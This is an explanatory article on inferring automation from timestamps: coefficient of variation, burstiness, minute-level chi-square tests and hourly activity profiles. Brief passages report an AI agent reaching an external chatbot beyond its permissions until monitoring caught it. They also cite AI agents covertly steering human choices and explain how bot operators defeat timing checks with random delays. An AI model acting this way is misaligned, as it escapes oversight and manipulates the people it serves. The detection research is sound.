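# Temporal activity patterns as evidence of automated operation

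## What a timestamp records

A temporal activity pattern is the record of when a person or program acts, including the hours and weekdays on which an account posts and the gaps between its actions. People sleep, tend to take weekends off and work in irregular spurts, while a program can run at any hour and on a fixed schedule. Researchers have used this difference to find automated accounts on social media and Wikipedia and, since early 2026, to judge whether AI agents act on their own.

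The same idea might also let outsiders tell, just from when an organization acts, whether people are still making its decisions. They can rarely watch it make a decision. Often they can see only when it acts, for instance when a company posts a notice or a platform takes down a video.

Part of the reason for asking is a worry about how much organizations will delegate to AI. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that people could lose their influence over the economy, culture and the state without any AI system seizing power, because competition would lead firms and governments to hand over one function after another. A firm that insisted on strict human oversight would probably fall behind rivals that did not. The paper proposes several ways to measure this drift, including tracking the fraction of major corporate decisions made mainly by AI. It also discusses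 requiring human oversight of critical decisions, but acknowledges that the more value a company loses by following such a rule, the more it gains by getting around it, and that some may delegate authority to AI "regardless of the spirit, or letter, of the law". A limit on delegation therefore needs someone who can check it, and the paper does not explain how an outsider would count the decisions.

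At present outsiders depend mostly on what organizations choose to tell them. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, 2026) describes how AI developers are passing their own research work to AI agents. By Anthropic's count, its Claude models led 26% of that work in August 2026, up from under 1% in February, where "led" means that the AI did most of a task from a general request while people supervised and approved the result. People at these companies still set the broad direction and make the most important decisions, such as whether to release a model. The public knows this only because the companies published it, and they publish such figures voluntarily, sporadically and each by its own metrics. Information about government can be just as hard to get. *New Records Obtained by EFF Expose More Problems with Medicare’s AI Experiment* (Cohen and Guariglia, 2026)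 recounts how the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, sued the US government in March 2026 for information about an AI-driven program that authorizes treatments in advance under Medicare, the public health insurance scheme.

Asking the organization may not settle the matter, even when it answers honestly. In 2026 the ICO, the UK's data protection regulator, looked at automated recruitment and concluded that many employers were probably relying on decisions that software made without meaningful human involvement. Most of those employers believed that their tools only supported decisions people made, according to a summary of the findings by the law firm DLA Piper (2026). Timestamps are appealing here because many are public and can be studied without a questionnaire.

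### Bots, agents and the people behind them

A bot is an account or program that acts without a person triggering each action. Under Wikipedia's bot policy, as worded in May 2024, other editors may assume that a bot needs no further human decisions once launched, whereas a semi-automated tool helps a user decide but leaves the decision to the user. A bot's operator is the person or body that sets it up and runs it. On Wikipedia, the operator is responsible for everything the bot does and must state on the bot's page whether it runs continuously, intermittently or at set intervals.

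Many accounts are semi-automated, operated partly by a person and partly by software. Chu, Gianvecchio and colleagues (2010), in *Who is Tweeting on Twitter*, called these accounts "cyborgs" and found that a large proportion of them belonged to companies and websites. Typically, an automated tool posted news or blog updates and an employee occasionally talked to customers. These accounts posted more than purely human or purely automated ones. Anyone who studies an organization's public activity should therefore expect some timestamps to come from a person and others from a program.

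Some of the programs involved are schedulers, which trigger actions at set times or intervals. A scheduler may do no more than send out text that a person finished days before. Its user can also pick the hours. Chu and colleagues noted that some of the more advanced Twitter bots could be set to post only between two given times of day, which let them concentrate on the daytime, when more people would see the posts.

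An AI agent is a program built on a language model that chooses and carries out its own steps toward a task. Agents often run on schedulers too. In *The Moltbook Illusion*, Li (2026) studied Moltbook, a forum exclusively for AI agents that opened in January 2026. The agents' software, OpenClaw, has a "heartbeat" that starts the agent every four hours or more. The agent looks through the forum, either posts or does not, and then goes dormant until the next heartbeat. The scheduler determines when the agent can act and the language model determines what it does, but the operator can also tell the agent to post at any time.

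An agent's activity may not look automated. In March 2026 an agent running on OpenClaw edited Wikipedia under the name TomWikiAssist. Gizmodo reported, citing the agent's own blog, that its operator had told it to edit the encyclopedia but that it chose the articles and made its changes without human approval. Older bots stood out by their speed and volume. The Wikipedian's *TomWikiAssist* recounts that this one edited at a human pace and that the volunteers who check new articles caught it by its prose. Some editors later wondered whether there was an agent at all, or only a person pretending to be one.

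### Intervals and chance

Most timing calculations start from the inter-event time, the time between two consecutive actions by the same actor. If the actions occur at times t₁, t₂, …, tₙ, each inter-event time is τᵢ = tᵢ − tᵢ₋₁, and n actions give n − 1 of them. Their standard deviation measures how far they typically fall from their mean, and is the square root of the average squared difference from that mean. Dividing the standard deviation by the mean gives the coefficient of variation (CoV).

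Suppose two accounts each post five times in 16 hours. The gaps between posts are 4.0, 4.1, 3.9 and 4.0 hours on the first account, and 0.1, 0.2, 0.1 and 15.6 hours on the second. Both have a mean gap of 4 hours, so a count of posts could not tell them apart. But the standard deviation is about 0.07 hours on the first and 6.7 hours on the second. Dividing by the mean gives a coefficient of variation (CoV) of about 0.02 for the first and 1.7 for the second. The CoV has no units, so it can be used to compare an account that posts every few minutes with one that posts every few weeks. Li describes timing as highly consistent at a CoV of 0.3, where the standard deviation is 30% of the average gap, and highly erratic at 2.0, where it is twice the average gap.

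(Four gaps are of course far too few to judge anybody by. In the second account a single long silence, perhaps a night's sleep, produces nearly the whole result.)

The usual baseline for judging whether a CoV is high or low is the Poisson process. Karsai and Jo (2024), in *Measuring and Modeling Bursty Human Phenomena*, define it as a process in which events occur at random, at a constant rate and independently of each other. Imagine time cut into very short slots, each with the same small chance of containing an event, whatever happened in earlier slots. If events occur at an average rate q, the probability of waiting longer than τ for the next one is e^(−qτ). The mean gap is then 1/q, and the mean of the squared gaps is 2/q². Subtracting the square of the mean leaves a variance of 1/q², so the standard deviation is also 1/q and the CoV is exactly 1, whatever the rate.

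Random timing of this kind is less even than most people would guess. At an average of six events a day, the mean gap is four hours, but about 12% of gaps are shorter than half an hour and about 5% are longer than twelve hours. A few posts close together followed by half a day of nothing therefore do not prove that anything changed.

*Modeling bursts and heavy tails in human dynamics* traces the Poisson process to Siméon Denis Poisson's work on probability and the administration of justice. The process later became the standard model of human activity, on the assumption that people carry out their tasks independently and at a constant rate. People don't act this way, if only because they sleep, but the process is still used as a baseline. The coefficient of variation (CoV) is the standard deviation of the intervals between actions divided by their mean. A perfectly regular schedule has a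 CoV of 0, a Poisson process has a CoV of 1, and values above 1 point to clusters of actions separated by long silences. Burstiness, a related measure, is calculated from the same mean and standard deviation and is zero for a Poisson process.

The CoV depends only on the spacing between timestamps, so an account that posts every day at 03:00 and one that posts every day at 10:00 get the same value. It also takes the timestamps as given and doesn't measure what happened at those moments.

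### From the case to the public record

A visible action usually involves several stages. A case arrives, which may be a complaint, an application or another event that calls for a response. Someone or something decides what to do, and someone may have to approve the decision. Then a person or a program carries it out, and at some point the result becomes public.

Take a company whose customers complain about a service failure on a Monday morning:

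| Stage | What happens | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Case arrives | Customers complain | Monday, 09:30 |
| Decision | An employee decides to apologize and writes a post | Monday, 10:15 |
| Approval | A manager agrees to the text | Monday, 11:00 |
| Execution | A scheduler sends the post | Tuesday, 03:00 |
| Publication | The platform displays it with a timestamp | Tuesday, 03:00 |

Outsiders see only the time the post was sent, which was three in the morning. If they take that as a sign of automation, they are right that a program sent it, but they would be wrong to think a program also decided to post it, because two people had made that decision the day before during office hours.

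Timestamps can also make automated decisions look like human ones. For example, a program might sort job applications overnight and mark most of them for rejection, and a clerk might then send the letters between ten and noon on weekdays. The letters' timestamps would fit a human work schedule even though no person chose whom to reject.

Some actions skip stages, and the stages are not always so far apart. Saving an edit on Wikipedia publishes it, so the timestamp is close to the moment of execution, and an agent such as TomWikiAssist, by its own account, had no approval stage at all. In a large organization, the stages can be days apart and in different departments. Latency, the time from a case's arrival to the decision on it, would be more direct evidence of who decided, but the timestamp on a finished post records neither the arrival nor the decision.

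An incident that OpenAI disclosed in September 2026 illustrates how much the missing times can matter. One of the company's AI agents had found a way to reach an external chatbot. Pistillo and colleagues quote the sequence: monitoring software raised a flag in under 15 minutes, an employee opened the case three minutes later, and the company shut the run down 2.5 hours after that. Together, these times show that software detected the problem, a person looked at it quickly, and stopping the agent took much longer. Someone who had only the time the run ended could reconstruct none of this. The fuller record is available only because OpenAI released it.

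Even a complete set of timestamps would not show how much a person contributed to a decision they approved. The ICO separates automated decision-making, where a system decides without meaningful human involvement, from decision support, where it only assists a person who decides. A manager's approval formally puts a case in the second category, though it may not belong there in practice. *Behavioural feasible set* (2026) draws on the economists Philippe Aghion and Jean Tirole's 1997 distinction between formal authority, the right to decide, and real authority, which goes to whoever controls the information and takes the initiative. An AI system that draws up the options and frames the trade-offs between them can gain real authority while managers keep the right to sign. Pistillo and colleagues make the same point about AI companies and cite a recent trial in which, 86% of the time, people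 picked the option that their AI agent had covert instructions to favor. Each of those choices would appear in a log as a human decision made during human working hours.

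## The hour, the weekday and the minute at which actions fall

The simplest check on a set of timestamps is whether the actions occur at hours when people are usually active. To do this, researchers build an activity profile. They convert each timestamp to the actor's local time, count the actions in each hour of the day and divide each count by the total, which gives 24 shares. Grouping by weekday gives seven shares, and grouping by both weekday and hour gives 168, one for each hour of the week.

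Two numbers capture most of what a daily profile can reveal about automation. One is its flatness, for which a common measure is entropy. If pₕ is the share of actions in hour h, the entropy is

H = −Σ pₕ log₂ pₕ

where an hour without actions adds nothing. H is 0 when all the actions fall in a single hour. It reaches its maximum of log₂ 24, or about 4.58 bits, when every hour has the same share. The other number is the longest regular silence, meaning the longest run of hours, counted across midnight, in which the actor does nothing on nearly any day.

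Entropy takes no account of the order of the hours, so it can miss a difference that the silence reveals. Take four imaginary accounts:

| When the account posts | Entropy | Longest regular silence |
|---|---|---|
| Equally in all 24 hours | 4.58 bits | None |
| Equally in the nine hours from 09:00 to 18:00 | 3.17 bits | 15 hours |
| Equally in nine hours scattered over day and night | 3.17 bits | 2 hours |
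| Only between 03:00 and 04:00 | 0 bits | 23 hours |

The accounts that post in nine hours of the day have the same entropy, but only the one that posts during office hours leaves its owner time to sleep. The account that posts only at three in the morning has the longest inactive period, but it probably uses a scheduler. Very flat and very narrow hourly profiles both suggest automation, and a person's profile usually falls between them.

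Neither number depends much on knowing where the actor lives, because a wrong time zone only rotates the profile. Both need plenty of data, though. If an account made 24 posts at random times, about nine of the 24 hours of the day would be empty by chance, and someone might mistake a few of them for sleep. With 240 random posts, an empty hour would almost never occur.

The silence has to be regular because bots go quiet too. Chu and colleagues found that bots on Twitter tended to stay inactive for long periods. Twitter had suspended some of them, and others seemed to be waiting for their operators to activate them. *Discerning Reliable Cyber Threat Indicators for Timely Cyber Threat Intelligence* (2023), which used 16 timing features to identify bots on Twitter, says that spammers may stop for a long time after a burst of posts, but that bots typically have fewer idle hours than people. A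 month of silence is therefore weak evidence either way, while six or seven quiet hours every night are what we'd expect from a person. It is safer to look for these quiet hours day by day, because someone who works nights in March and days in April has a fairly flat profile over the two months, despite having slept every day.

### The human day and week

People's hourly activity follows the circadian rhythm, the daily cycle of activity and rest that comes from sleep. In *Circadian Patterns of Wikipedia Editorial Activity*, Yasseri, Sumi and Kertész (2012) measured this rhythm in 34 language editions of Wikipedia; the English edition alone had 455 million edits. They sorted every edit by hour, using one time zone for each language. In most editions, activity was lowest around 6 a.m., rose quickly until noon, increased slightly until about 9 p.m. and then fell during the night. Phone calls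 and instant messages follow similar curves.

Activity falls much further at night on some Wikipedia editions than on others. Yasseri and colleagues called the difference between an edition's busiest and quietest hours its "sleep depth", which would be zero for an edition equally active at all hours. It was 5.6 for Italian and 5.3 for Hungarian, but only 2.7 for English and 2.3 for Simple English, an edition in easier language. The English edition has a lower sleep depth than the Italian because its editors live in more time zones, so some are awake while others are asleep.

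The researchers used this to estimate where the editors were. They averaged the curves of the ten editions whose activity fell lowest at night to get a standard human day, shifted copies of it to different time zones, and looked for the mixture that best fitted each of the more geographically widespread editions. Five shifted copies reproduced the English curve well, with only about half of the activity coming from North America. A nearly flat profile can therefore come entirely from people who sleep at normal local hours. Similarly, a company with night shifts or staff in several time zones may be active around the clock without any automation.

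Daily activity patterns also differ between cultures. Villamil Carrillo and Gandica (2026), in *Temporal patterns of preferences through Wikipedia editing in different languages*, studied eleven Wikipedia editions from 2001 to 2010 and averaged the activity in each hour of the week. The Vietnamese edition had three daily peaks, at about 09:00, 15:00 and 21:00. The Japanese edition had a single peak between 21:00 and 22:00 on both weekdays and weekends. On the Spanish edition, the number of active editors peaked at 20:00 on weekdays and 18:00 at weekends.

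Weekend activity is a weaker signal of automation than night activity. Yasseri and colleagues found that the English, German, Spanish, Portuguese and Italian editions were busiest on working days, whereas in many others a large part of the editing took place at weekends. Editors of the Danish, Swedish, Norwegian and Finnish editions did very little on Saturdays. The Arabic and Persian editions were active on Fridays as well as Saturdays and Sundays, which fits with Friday being a public holiday in most of the countries concerned. In Villamil Carrillo and Gandica's data, the French edition was most active on Sundays. Steady activity through the weekend would be unusual for office work, but it is very weak evidence of automation among volunteers, many of whom edit when they are not at work.

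These baselines may also contain some bots. Yasseri and colleagues counted every edit, although they left out two editions partly because programs had generated many of the articles. Villamil Carrillo and Gandica removed every account with "bot" in its name, a rule that misses bots with other names and would remove a human editor called Abbott. With millions of edits per edition, a few such mistakes would hardly change the overall curve, but undetected bots that made many edits could make human editors look more active at night than they were.

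### Bots and organizations on Twitter

Chu and colleagues could compare people with bots directly because they had sorted several thousand Twitter accounts by hand into humans, bots and semi-automated accounts. They did so mainly by reading the posts, usually 60 or more per account, and looking for original and specific remarks that a person would make. This matters for the timing results, because bots picked out by their hours would naturally keep different hours from people.

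The human accounts posted more on weekdays than at weekends and more in the daytime, mostly during office hours. The bots posted about equally every day and almost equally at every hour, apart from a small drop late at night. Semi-automated accounts were busiest on Monday, declined to a low on Saturday and rose slightly on Sunday. Chu and colleagues put this down to the news and blog feeds that many of them carried, since news sites and blogs publish a lot at the start of the week. The timing of these automated posts therefore depended on the people who wrote the articles.

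These are averages over many accounts, so a flat curve does not mean that each bot was active around the clock. A thousand bots that each post once a day, at times spread across the day, would also produce a flat curve. Research quoted in Discover's *Statistics catch Twitter bots in the act* found that bots' activity peaked at various times, probably because it followed no daily routine. Personal accounts in the same research became busier through the day and peaked at 9 p.m. Managed accounts, such as those of companies, posted mostly between 9 a.m. and 6 p.m., with a dip at noon that the researchers attributed to lunch.

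Palosaari, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *My Views Do Not Reflect Those of My Employer*, found much the same at organizations in Finland. They collected the tweets from 2017 to 2022 of 8,384 accounts belonging to 241 organizations involved in climate policy, including companies, ministries, parties and charities. Official accounts were more active in office hours and on working days, while the personal accounts of executives and other staff slowed down less in the evenings and at weekends. This fits the explanation that organizations pay someone to run the official account during working hours.

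But the official accounts also had a prominent peak on workday mornings, which may come from scheduled posts. The peak alone can't confirm this, because an employee would likely choose the same time whether posting by hand or using a scheduler. Palosaari and colleagues found that the gaps between posts looked human and concluded that people ran most of the accounts by hand. The human baseline for an organization is therefore activity during office hours and quiet weekends, which is also the easiest pattern to set in a scheduler.

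### Counting by minute and second

The hour at which an account posts is a poor guide to automation, partly because people have strong habits about hours. Their habits about minutes are much weaker. Someone who posts after lunch doesn't usually care whether it is 13:12 or 13:47, let alone which second it is, but a scheduler tends to start jobs at set times such as the full hour. Zhang and Paxson used this difference in 2011 for a test that needs only the timestamps of an account's public posts.

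Lundberg, Nordqvist and Matosevic (2018), in *On-the-fly Detection of Autogenerated Tweets*, explain the calculation and use it in a detector of their own. They discard the date and the hour of each post and keep the minute. Then they divide the 60 minutes of the hour into equal bins and count the posts in each. If the minute is a matter of chance, every bin should have about the same number. The chi-square statistic measures how far the counts depart from that:

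χ² = Σ (Oᵢ − Eᵢ)² / Eᵢ

Here Oᵢ is the number of posts observed in bin i and Eᵢ is the number expected, which is the total number of posts divided by the number of bins. Lundberg and colleagues then calculate the p-value, the probability that chance alone would produce a χ² at least this large. They repeat the test for the seconds within the minute. They leave out hours because people sleep, work and study, which makes an even spread of posts over the day unlikely.

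Suppose an account has made 240 posts. If they fell at random minutes, each of the 12 five-minute bins in the hour would be expected to hold 20. Instead, 90 fall in the first five minutes of the hour, and the other 150 are spread evenly over the remaining 11 bins, at about 13.6 each. The first bin contributes (90 − 20)² / 20 = 245 to the chi-squared statistic. Each of the others contributes (13.6 − 20)² / 20, or about 2, which adds 22 in all. The total is about 267. Random timing would produce a value above 31 only once in a thousand times, so chance is not a believable explanation.

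A less extreme pattern would also pass the threshold of 31. With 240 posts, 44 in one bin and the rest spread evenly would be enough. The result depends heavily on the number of posts. With only 24 posts, the proportions in the earlier example give a χ² of 26.7, which is below the threshold. With 2,400 posts, the test can detect mild habits. A share of 11.5% in one bin, rather than the expected 8.3%, would then pass the threshold, and a person who often posts just as meetings end could reach that share without any software.

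Posts can also be spread too evenly. A program that posts every five minutes puts the same number of posts into each of the 12 bins, so χ² is zero. Randomly timed posts would produce a value below about 1.8 only once in a thousand times. *Identification of Twitter Bots Based on an Explainable Machine Learning Framework* (2021), a study of the 2020 US election, therefore treats both extremely uneven and extremely even posting times as signs of a bot.

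According to Shevtsov, Antonakaki and colleagues (2020) in *Discovery and classification of Twitter bots*, Zhang and Paxson applied their test to 106,573 public Twitter accounts and concluded that 16% of active accounts were highly automated. Twitter at that time displayed the software used to send each post, and some accounts appeared to post only through the website, as a person would. Zhang and Paxson found that 11% of these were automated accounts with a false label. Timing can therefore help reveal automation even when the operator fakes the label.

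However, the test detects the use of a scheduler. A press officer who writes every post personally and schedules them all for the hour will fail it as badly as a spam program. The test can also miss automated posts that a person triggers. Lundberg and colleagues mention an app that composes a message about the beer its user is drinking, so the timing of these automated messages depends on when the user has a beer.

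The test may also add little to what can be learned from the text of the posts. Lundberg and colleagues trained one detector on the text and basic details of tweets, and another that also used each account's posting history, including the results of the minute and second tests. On a set of about 5,000 tweets, the first made 27 errors and the second 26. The researchers explain that most of the punctual bots repeated the same phrases, such as weather reports, so the first detector could already identify them from the text. One bot posted about tourist attractions exactly every eight hours, with p-values close to zero, but the second detector still classified its tweet as human because the other evidence outweighed the timing. These results are reasonable evidence against relying on timing when bots are repetitive, but they don't show how well the test would work on bots with varied text.

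*Broker Bots* (2014) offers less support for timing as evidence of automation. It examined automated activity on Twitter during major events and found that bots and other accounts had similar posting patterns, including among the accounts that posted most. Perhaps this is because people and programs respond to the same news at the same moments during a big event.

### Programs that keep human hours

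An operator who knows about activity profiles can easily produce one that looks human. The setting that kept some Twitter bots to the daytime may not have been meant as a disguise, because it also helped them stay within Twitter's limit on requests from a program.

A job that runs on the hour from 08:00 to 22:00 leaves a convincing overnight gap, but all its posts fall in the first minute or so of the hour. The chi-square test flags this pattern immediately, which is a good reason to use both checks. An operator who knows about both can use a line or two of code to add a random delay of up to an hour to each post, which spreads the minutes evenly and removes the evidence. A program that passes both checks may therefore just have a more careful operator than one that fails.

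In *Five Incidents, One Theme*, Verkamp and Gupta examined five political events of 2011 and 2012, two related to China and one each in Syria, Russia and Mexico, in which spammers flooded the Twitter hashtags that protesters were using. They found that spammers were coming to mimic human activity closely, and that the campaigns varied too much to generalize about easily. The feature all five shared was the way the spammers set up their accounts, registering them in blocks with automatically generated usernames, rather than the timing of the spam.

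The study of the 2020 US election warns that bots imitated people so closely that timing alone could hardly identify them, and it uses timing as one input among others.

Comparing accounts can reveal automation that isn't visible in any one account's activity. Shevtsov and colleagues collected 720 million tweets by Greek-speaking users from 2016 to 2018 and looked for accounts that posted nearly the same text within ten minutes of each other. Anyone might do this once, so they kept only the accounts that did it repeatedly. This left 1,850 accounts that the same software seemed to control at least in part. Each of these might have been inactive at night and posted at random minutes. It's not certain how many were bots. When the researchers checked the accounts with Botometer, an established bot detector, it scored 1,414 of them and rated only 595 of those as likely bots.

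Programs that reply to people are active at human hours, even if nobody planned it. Suppose a company's chatbot replies to every customer within seconds, day and night. Customers mostly write between breakfast and bedtime, so the replies peak in the daytime and drop at night. Customers also write at random minutes, so the replies pass the minute test too. This pattern reflects when customers write, so an analyst studying the chatbot itself has to know when each message arrived and measure how long the reply took. The election study measured a similar delay for retweets, which are reposts of other people's tweets. For each account, it recorded the shortest, longest and average delay between the original tweet and the retweet, and how much the delay varied.

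## The intervals between actions

Two accounts can have the same hourly profile but different gaps between their posts. One might post every 45 minutes through the working day, while the other posts several times in ten minutes, goes quiet for two hours and starts again, at different times each day. Averaged over a few months, both profiles would be roughly level from nine to five.

People tend to act in bursts, leaving many very short gaps between actions, a few very long ones, and fewer medium-length ones than random timing would produce. Researchers therefore often treat even spacing as a sign of software. How reliable this sign is depends partly on why people act in bursts, which researchers have disputed since 2005.

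### Why people act in bursts

Barabási (2005), in *The origin of bursts and heavy tails in human dynamics*, used the e-mail records of several thousand people. He plotted the gaps between one user's e-mails and found that the probability of a gap of length τ was roughly proportional to 1/τ, so a two-day gap was about half as likely as a one-day gap. In a Poisson process with an average gap of four hours, a two-day gap would be about 400 times less likely than a one-day gap. The user's distribution has a "heavy tail", meaning that very long gaps stay fairly common. *Modeling bursts and heavy tails in human dynamics* describes similar bursts in letter writing, web browsing, library visits and stock trading.

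Barabási attributes this pattern to people doing the most urgent thing first. In his model, a person keeps a list of tasks, each with a random priority between 0 and 1. At every step the person does the task with the highest priority and adds a new one. If the list has two tasks, a leftover task with a priority of 0.5 has an even chance of outranking each new task, so it waits two steps on average. A leftover task with a priority of 0.01 outranks only one new task in a hundred, so it waits 100 steps on average. Most tasks get done almost at once, while a few wait a very long time. In simulations, the waiting times followed the same 1/τ curve as the e-mail gaps.

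The heavy tail disappears if the person does the tasks in random order or in order of arrival, the orders Barabási considered typical of service counters and computers. If he is right, bursts are a sign that somebody is choosing what to do next, which is close to what an outside observer wants to detect.

Barabási tested the idea by measuring how long the same user took to answer messages. The reply times also followed 1/τ and did not correlate with message size, so the delays did not come from slow reading. But *Comment on The origin of bursts and heavy tails in human dynamics* argues that the power laws were an artifact of his analysis and that a log-normal distribution, in which the logarithms of the gaps form a bell curve, may fit better. The model also explains how long a task waits rather than the time between two e-mails, a limitation Barabási acknowledged in *Burstiness and Memory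 in Complex Systems* (Goh and Barabási, 2008).

*A Poissonian explanation for heavy tails in e-mail communication* (Malmgren, Stouffer and colleagues, 2009) gives a rival account that does not involve priorities. Its example is a student who sends three e-mails before a morning class, one after lunch and four in the evening, and has no e-mail access at weekends. The gaps between her e-mails range from a minute to several days because she works in sessions (runs of actions with no long break), sleeps, and takes weekends off.

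Their model has two layers. Sessions begin at random, but at a rate that changes with the hour and the weekday:

ρ(t) = N_w · p_d(t) · p_w(t)

N_w is the average number of sessions per week, and p_d(t) and p_w(t) describe how likely a session is to start at each time of day and on each day of the week. Once a session has begun, the person sends further e-mails as an ordinary Poisson process with a fast, constant average rate, then returns to the slow process. The heavy tail comes from mixing gaps of very different lengths: minutes within a session, hours between sessions, and whole nights and weekends.

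Malmgren and colleagues tested the power law and the model of cycles and sessions on 83 days of e-mail records from 394 people at a European university. The records contained more gaps of between 16 and 32 hours than a smooth power law allows, as would be expected if people usually write during the same eight hours each day. At the 5% significance level, the test rejected the power law for 344 people and the model of cycles and sessions for one.

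At this level, even a correct model should fail for about 20 of the 394 people by chance. A single failure suggests that the test was easy to pass, because the researchers fitted the model's curves separately to each person's data. They compared the model with a bare power law, but not with a version of Barabási's model that included nights and weekends. They acknowledged that such a version might do equally well, but preferred their own because it is simpler. They have strong evidence that daily and weekly cycles shape the gaps, but much weaker evidence on whether people also set priorities.

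Later work mostly supports the cycles. *Poissonian bursts in e-mail correspondence* (2009) reports that the same model also reproduces how bursts of e-mail cluster, though it still calls the origin of the heavy tails controversial. *Scheduling Broadcasts in a Network of Timelines* (Manzoor, Kwak and Kalnis, 2015) studied a year of posts on Sina Weibo, a Chinese platform similar to Twitter. The gaps between posts followed a power law overall but departed from it every 24 hours. They also showed a dip at seven hours and a bump at ten, probably because people started posting again after a day's work. In 2015, Ferraz Costa and colleagues built on the same pattern with the Rest-Sleep-and-Comment model, which represents a user who posts in sessions, rests between them and sleeps at night. They used departures from the model to look for bots.

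Neither explanation requires a person, which limits how much the dispute matters for detecting automation. Barabási produced his heavy tails in a computer simulation with a two-item list. A program that runs in short sessions and stops at night would also fit Malmgren and colleagues' model.

### Burstiness as a number

The usual measure is the burstiness parameter, B, which Kim and Jo (2016), in *Measuring burstiness for finite event sequences*, credit to Goh and Barabási. With σ for the standard deviation of the gaps and μ for their mean,

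B = (σ − μ) / (σ + μ)

Dividing the top and bottom by μ turns this into a function of the coefficient of variation (CoV):

B = (CoV − 1) / (CoV + 1)

B therefore contains the same information as the CoV, rescaled to a range from −1 to 1. It is −1 for perfectly even gaps, 0 for a Poisson process and close to 1 for extreme bursts. Li used CoVs of 0.3 and 2.0 as markers of consistent and erratic timing in AI agents, which correspond to B values of about −0.54 and 0.33.

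Here are two short series of gaps, in minutes, each with a mean of 30:

| Gaps | Standard deviation | CoV | B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 28, 30, 31, 29, 32 | 1.4 | 0.05 | −0.91 |
| 1, 2, 1, 3, 143 | 56.5 | 1.88 | 0.31 |

The first series is almost perfectly regular. The second is about as bursty as five gaps can be, with five posts in quick succession and then a silence of more than two hours, but its B is only 0.31 because the number of gaps limits how high B can go. The CoV is highest when one gap takes up all the time and the others are zero. With n gaps, that maximum is √(n − 1), which is 2 for five gaps, so B cannot exceed (2 − 1)/(2 + 1), or 0.33.

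Kim and Jo worked out how the length of a series affects B. Random timing also scores slightly below zero in a short series:

| Number of gaps | B for random timing | Highest possible B |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | −0.10 | 0.33 |
| 10 | −0.05 | 0.50 |
| 100 | −0.01 | 0.82 |
| 1,000 | 0.00 | 0.94 |

This is a practical problem because most people post rarely. Kim and Jo clearly saw the ceiling in a year of American Twitter data, about 698 million tweets from 5.5 million accounts. Comparing B across these accounts would partly measure how much each one posted.

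Their correction rescales the measure so that even, random and maximally bursty series score −1, 0 and 1 whatever their length. Writing r for the CoV, it is

Aₙ = (√(n+1) · r − √(n−1)) / ((√(n+1) − 2) · r + √(n−1))

Kim and Jo treat the period of observation as a loop, in which the last action is followed by the first, so n is the number of both actions and gaps. For the two series above, n is 5 and the corrected values are about −0.93 and 0.92. The regular series' score hardly changes, while the bursty one's rises from middling to nearly the maximum. Karsai and Jo also present the corrected measure as free of the problem. *Ratio of Quantiles Indicates Burstiness with Fewer False Negatives* (2026) proposes replacing B with a ratio of quantiles to avoid missing bursty series.

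Kim and Jo offer a second correction for actors that cannot act twice in quick succession, for example because a website enforces a waiting time. If an account makes ten posts and must leave at least a twentieth of the observation period between consecutive posts, its B cannot exceed 0.2. Without the correction, the rule's effect on B would look like a habit of the account.

Corrections of this kind do not account for the order of the gaps, so shuffling the gaps would leave B unchanged. Suppose an account's gaps alternate between 5 and 55 minutes. The mean is 30 minutes, the standard deviation is 25 minutes and B is −0.09, which is almost the value for random timing, even though anyone could predict the next post to the minute.

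### Predictability and the entropy test

To classify Twitter accounts as human, bot or semi-automated, Chu and colleagues used a measure that does depend on the order of the gaps. It captures how uncertain the next gap is, given the gaps before it.

They first sort the gaps into a fixed number of bins by length, which turns the record into a string of bin numbers. They then calculate the entropy of sequences of m consecutive bin numbers, using the formula given earlier for hourly profiles but with each sequence's share in place of each hour's. Subtracting the entropy of sequences of length m − 1 gives the conditional entropy, the uncertainty that remains about the last gap once the earlier ones are known.

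In the example of alternating gaps, half of the gaps fall in the short bin and half in the long bin, so the entropy of single gaps is 1 bit. Only two pairs occur, short–long and long–short, so the entropy of pairs is also 1 bit. The conditional entropy is the difference between the two, which is zero because each gap determines the next. If the same gaps came in random order, all four pairs would be equally common, the entropy of pairs would be 2 bits and the conditional entropy would be 1 bit.

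The trouble with real data is that long sequences soon stop repeating. With five bins there are 625 possible sequences of four gaps, so in a record of 100 gaps most of them would appear once or never. A sequence that has occurred only once seems to predict its last gap perfectly, and the conditional entropy falls towards zero even for a person who posts at random. Chu and colleagues therefore used a corrected version:

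CCE(m) = CE(m) + perc(m) · EN(1)

CE(m) is the conditional entropy, perc(m) is the share of sequences of length m that occur only once, and EN(1) is the entropy of single gaps. As m grows, CE(m) shrinks and the penalty, perc(m) × EN(1), rises. The estimate is the lowest sum of the two over all m. A low estimate points to a regular or repeating schedule. The estimate was calculated only for accounts with more than 100 tweets, because a few dozen gaps are not enough to reveal a pattern.

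High entropy is reasonable to expect in the intervals between people's actions. Goh and Barabási found that in e-mail, phone calls, library loans and similar activities, the length of one interval was a poor predictor of the length of the next.

Chu and colleagues trained the classifier on 1,000 of their hand-sorted accounts of each class and tested it on another 3,000:

| Label given by hand | Classified as human | Classified as semi-automated | Classified as bot |
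|---|---|---|---|
| Human | 949 | 51 | 0 |
| Semi-automated | 98 | 828 | 74 |
| Bot | 0 | 63 | 937 |

The classifier never confused a human with a bot, and nearly all its difficulty was with accounts that were partly both. This result is impressive, but it depended only partly on timing. The classifier also used spam-like wording, the share of tweets containing links, and the software that sent each tweet. Entropy, links and sending software were among the features that contributed most, and Chu and colleagues did not report how well entropy would do without the other two. The people who labeled the accounts had also counted spam and suspicious links as signs of a bot, so the classifier used some of the same clues they did.

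They expected that bots could imitate human timing only by posting much less. This is partly right. The job described earlier, which posts on the hour from 08:00 to 22:00, would send 75 posts a week with weekends off, compared with 168 if it posted every hour of the week. That reduction would matter to a spammer but not to an organization that posts only a few times a day.

### Classification by timing alone

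*Scaling-Laws of Human Broadcast Communication* (Tavares and Faisal, 2013) provides a cleaner test because it uses only timestamps. It is the research that Discover quoted on the hours when accounts post. Tavares and Faisal chose 100 personal accounts, 100 accounts managed for large corporations, and 100 bots from online lists. After they dropped users with no stated time zone, 86 personal, 91 managed and 67 bot accounts remained, with about 165,000 tweets in all.

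Their method, a naive Bayes classifier, works by comparison. From the accounts whose type is known, it calculates how common each length of gap and each time of day is for each type. For a new account, it looks up how probable each tweet's timing would be under each type, adds the logarithms of these probabilities and chooses the type with the highest total. In one set of trials, Tavares and Faisal left out each account in turn and classified it from the others:

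| Timing information used | Personal or managed | Personal, managed or bot |
|---|---|---|
| Gaps only | 71.5% | 54.2% |
| Time of day only | 78.5% | 70.6% |
| Both | 83.1% | 73.1% |
| Guessing | 50% | 33.3% |

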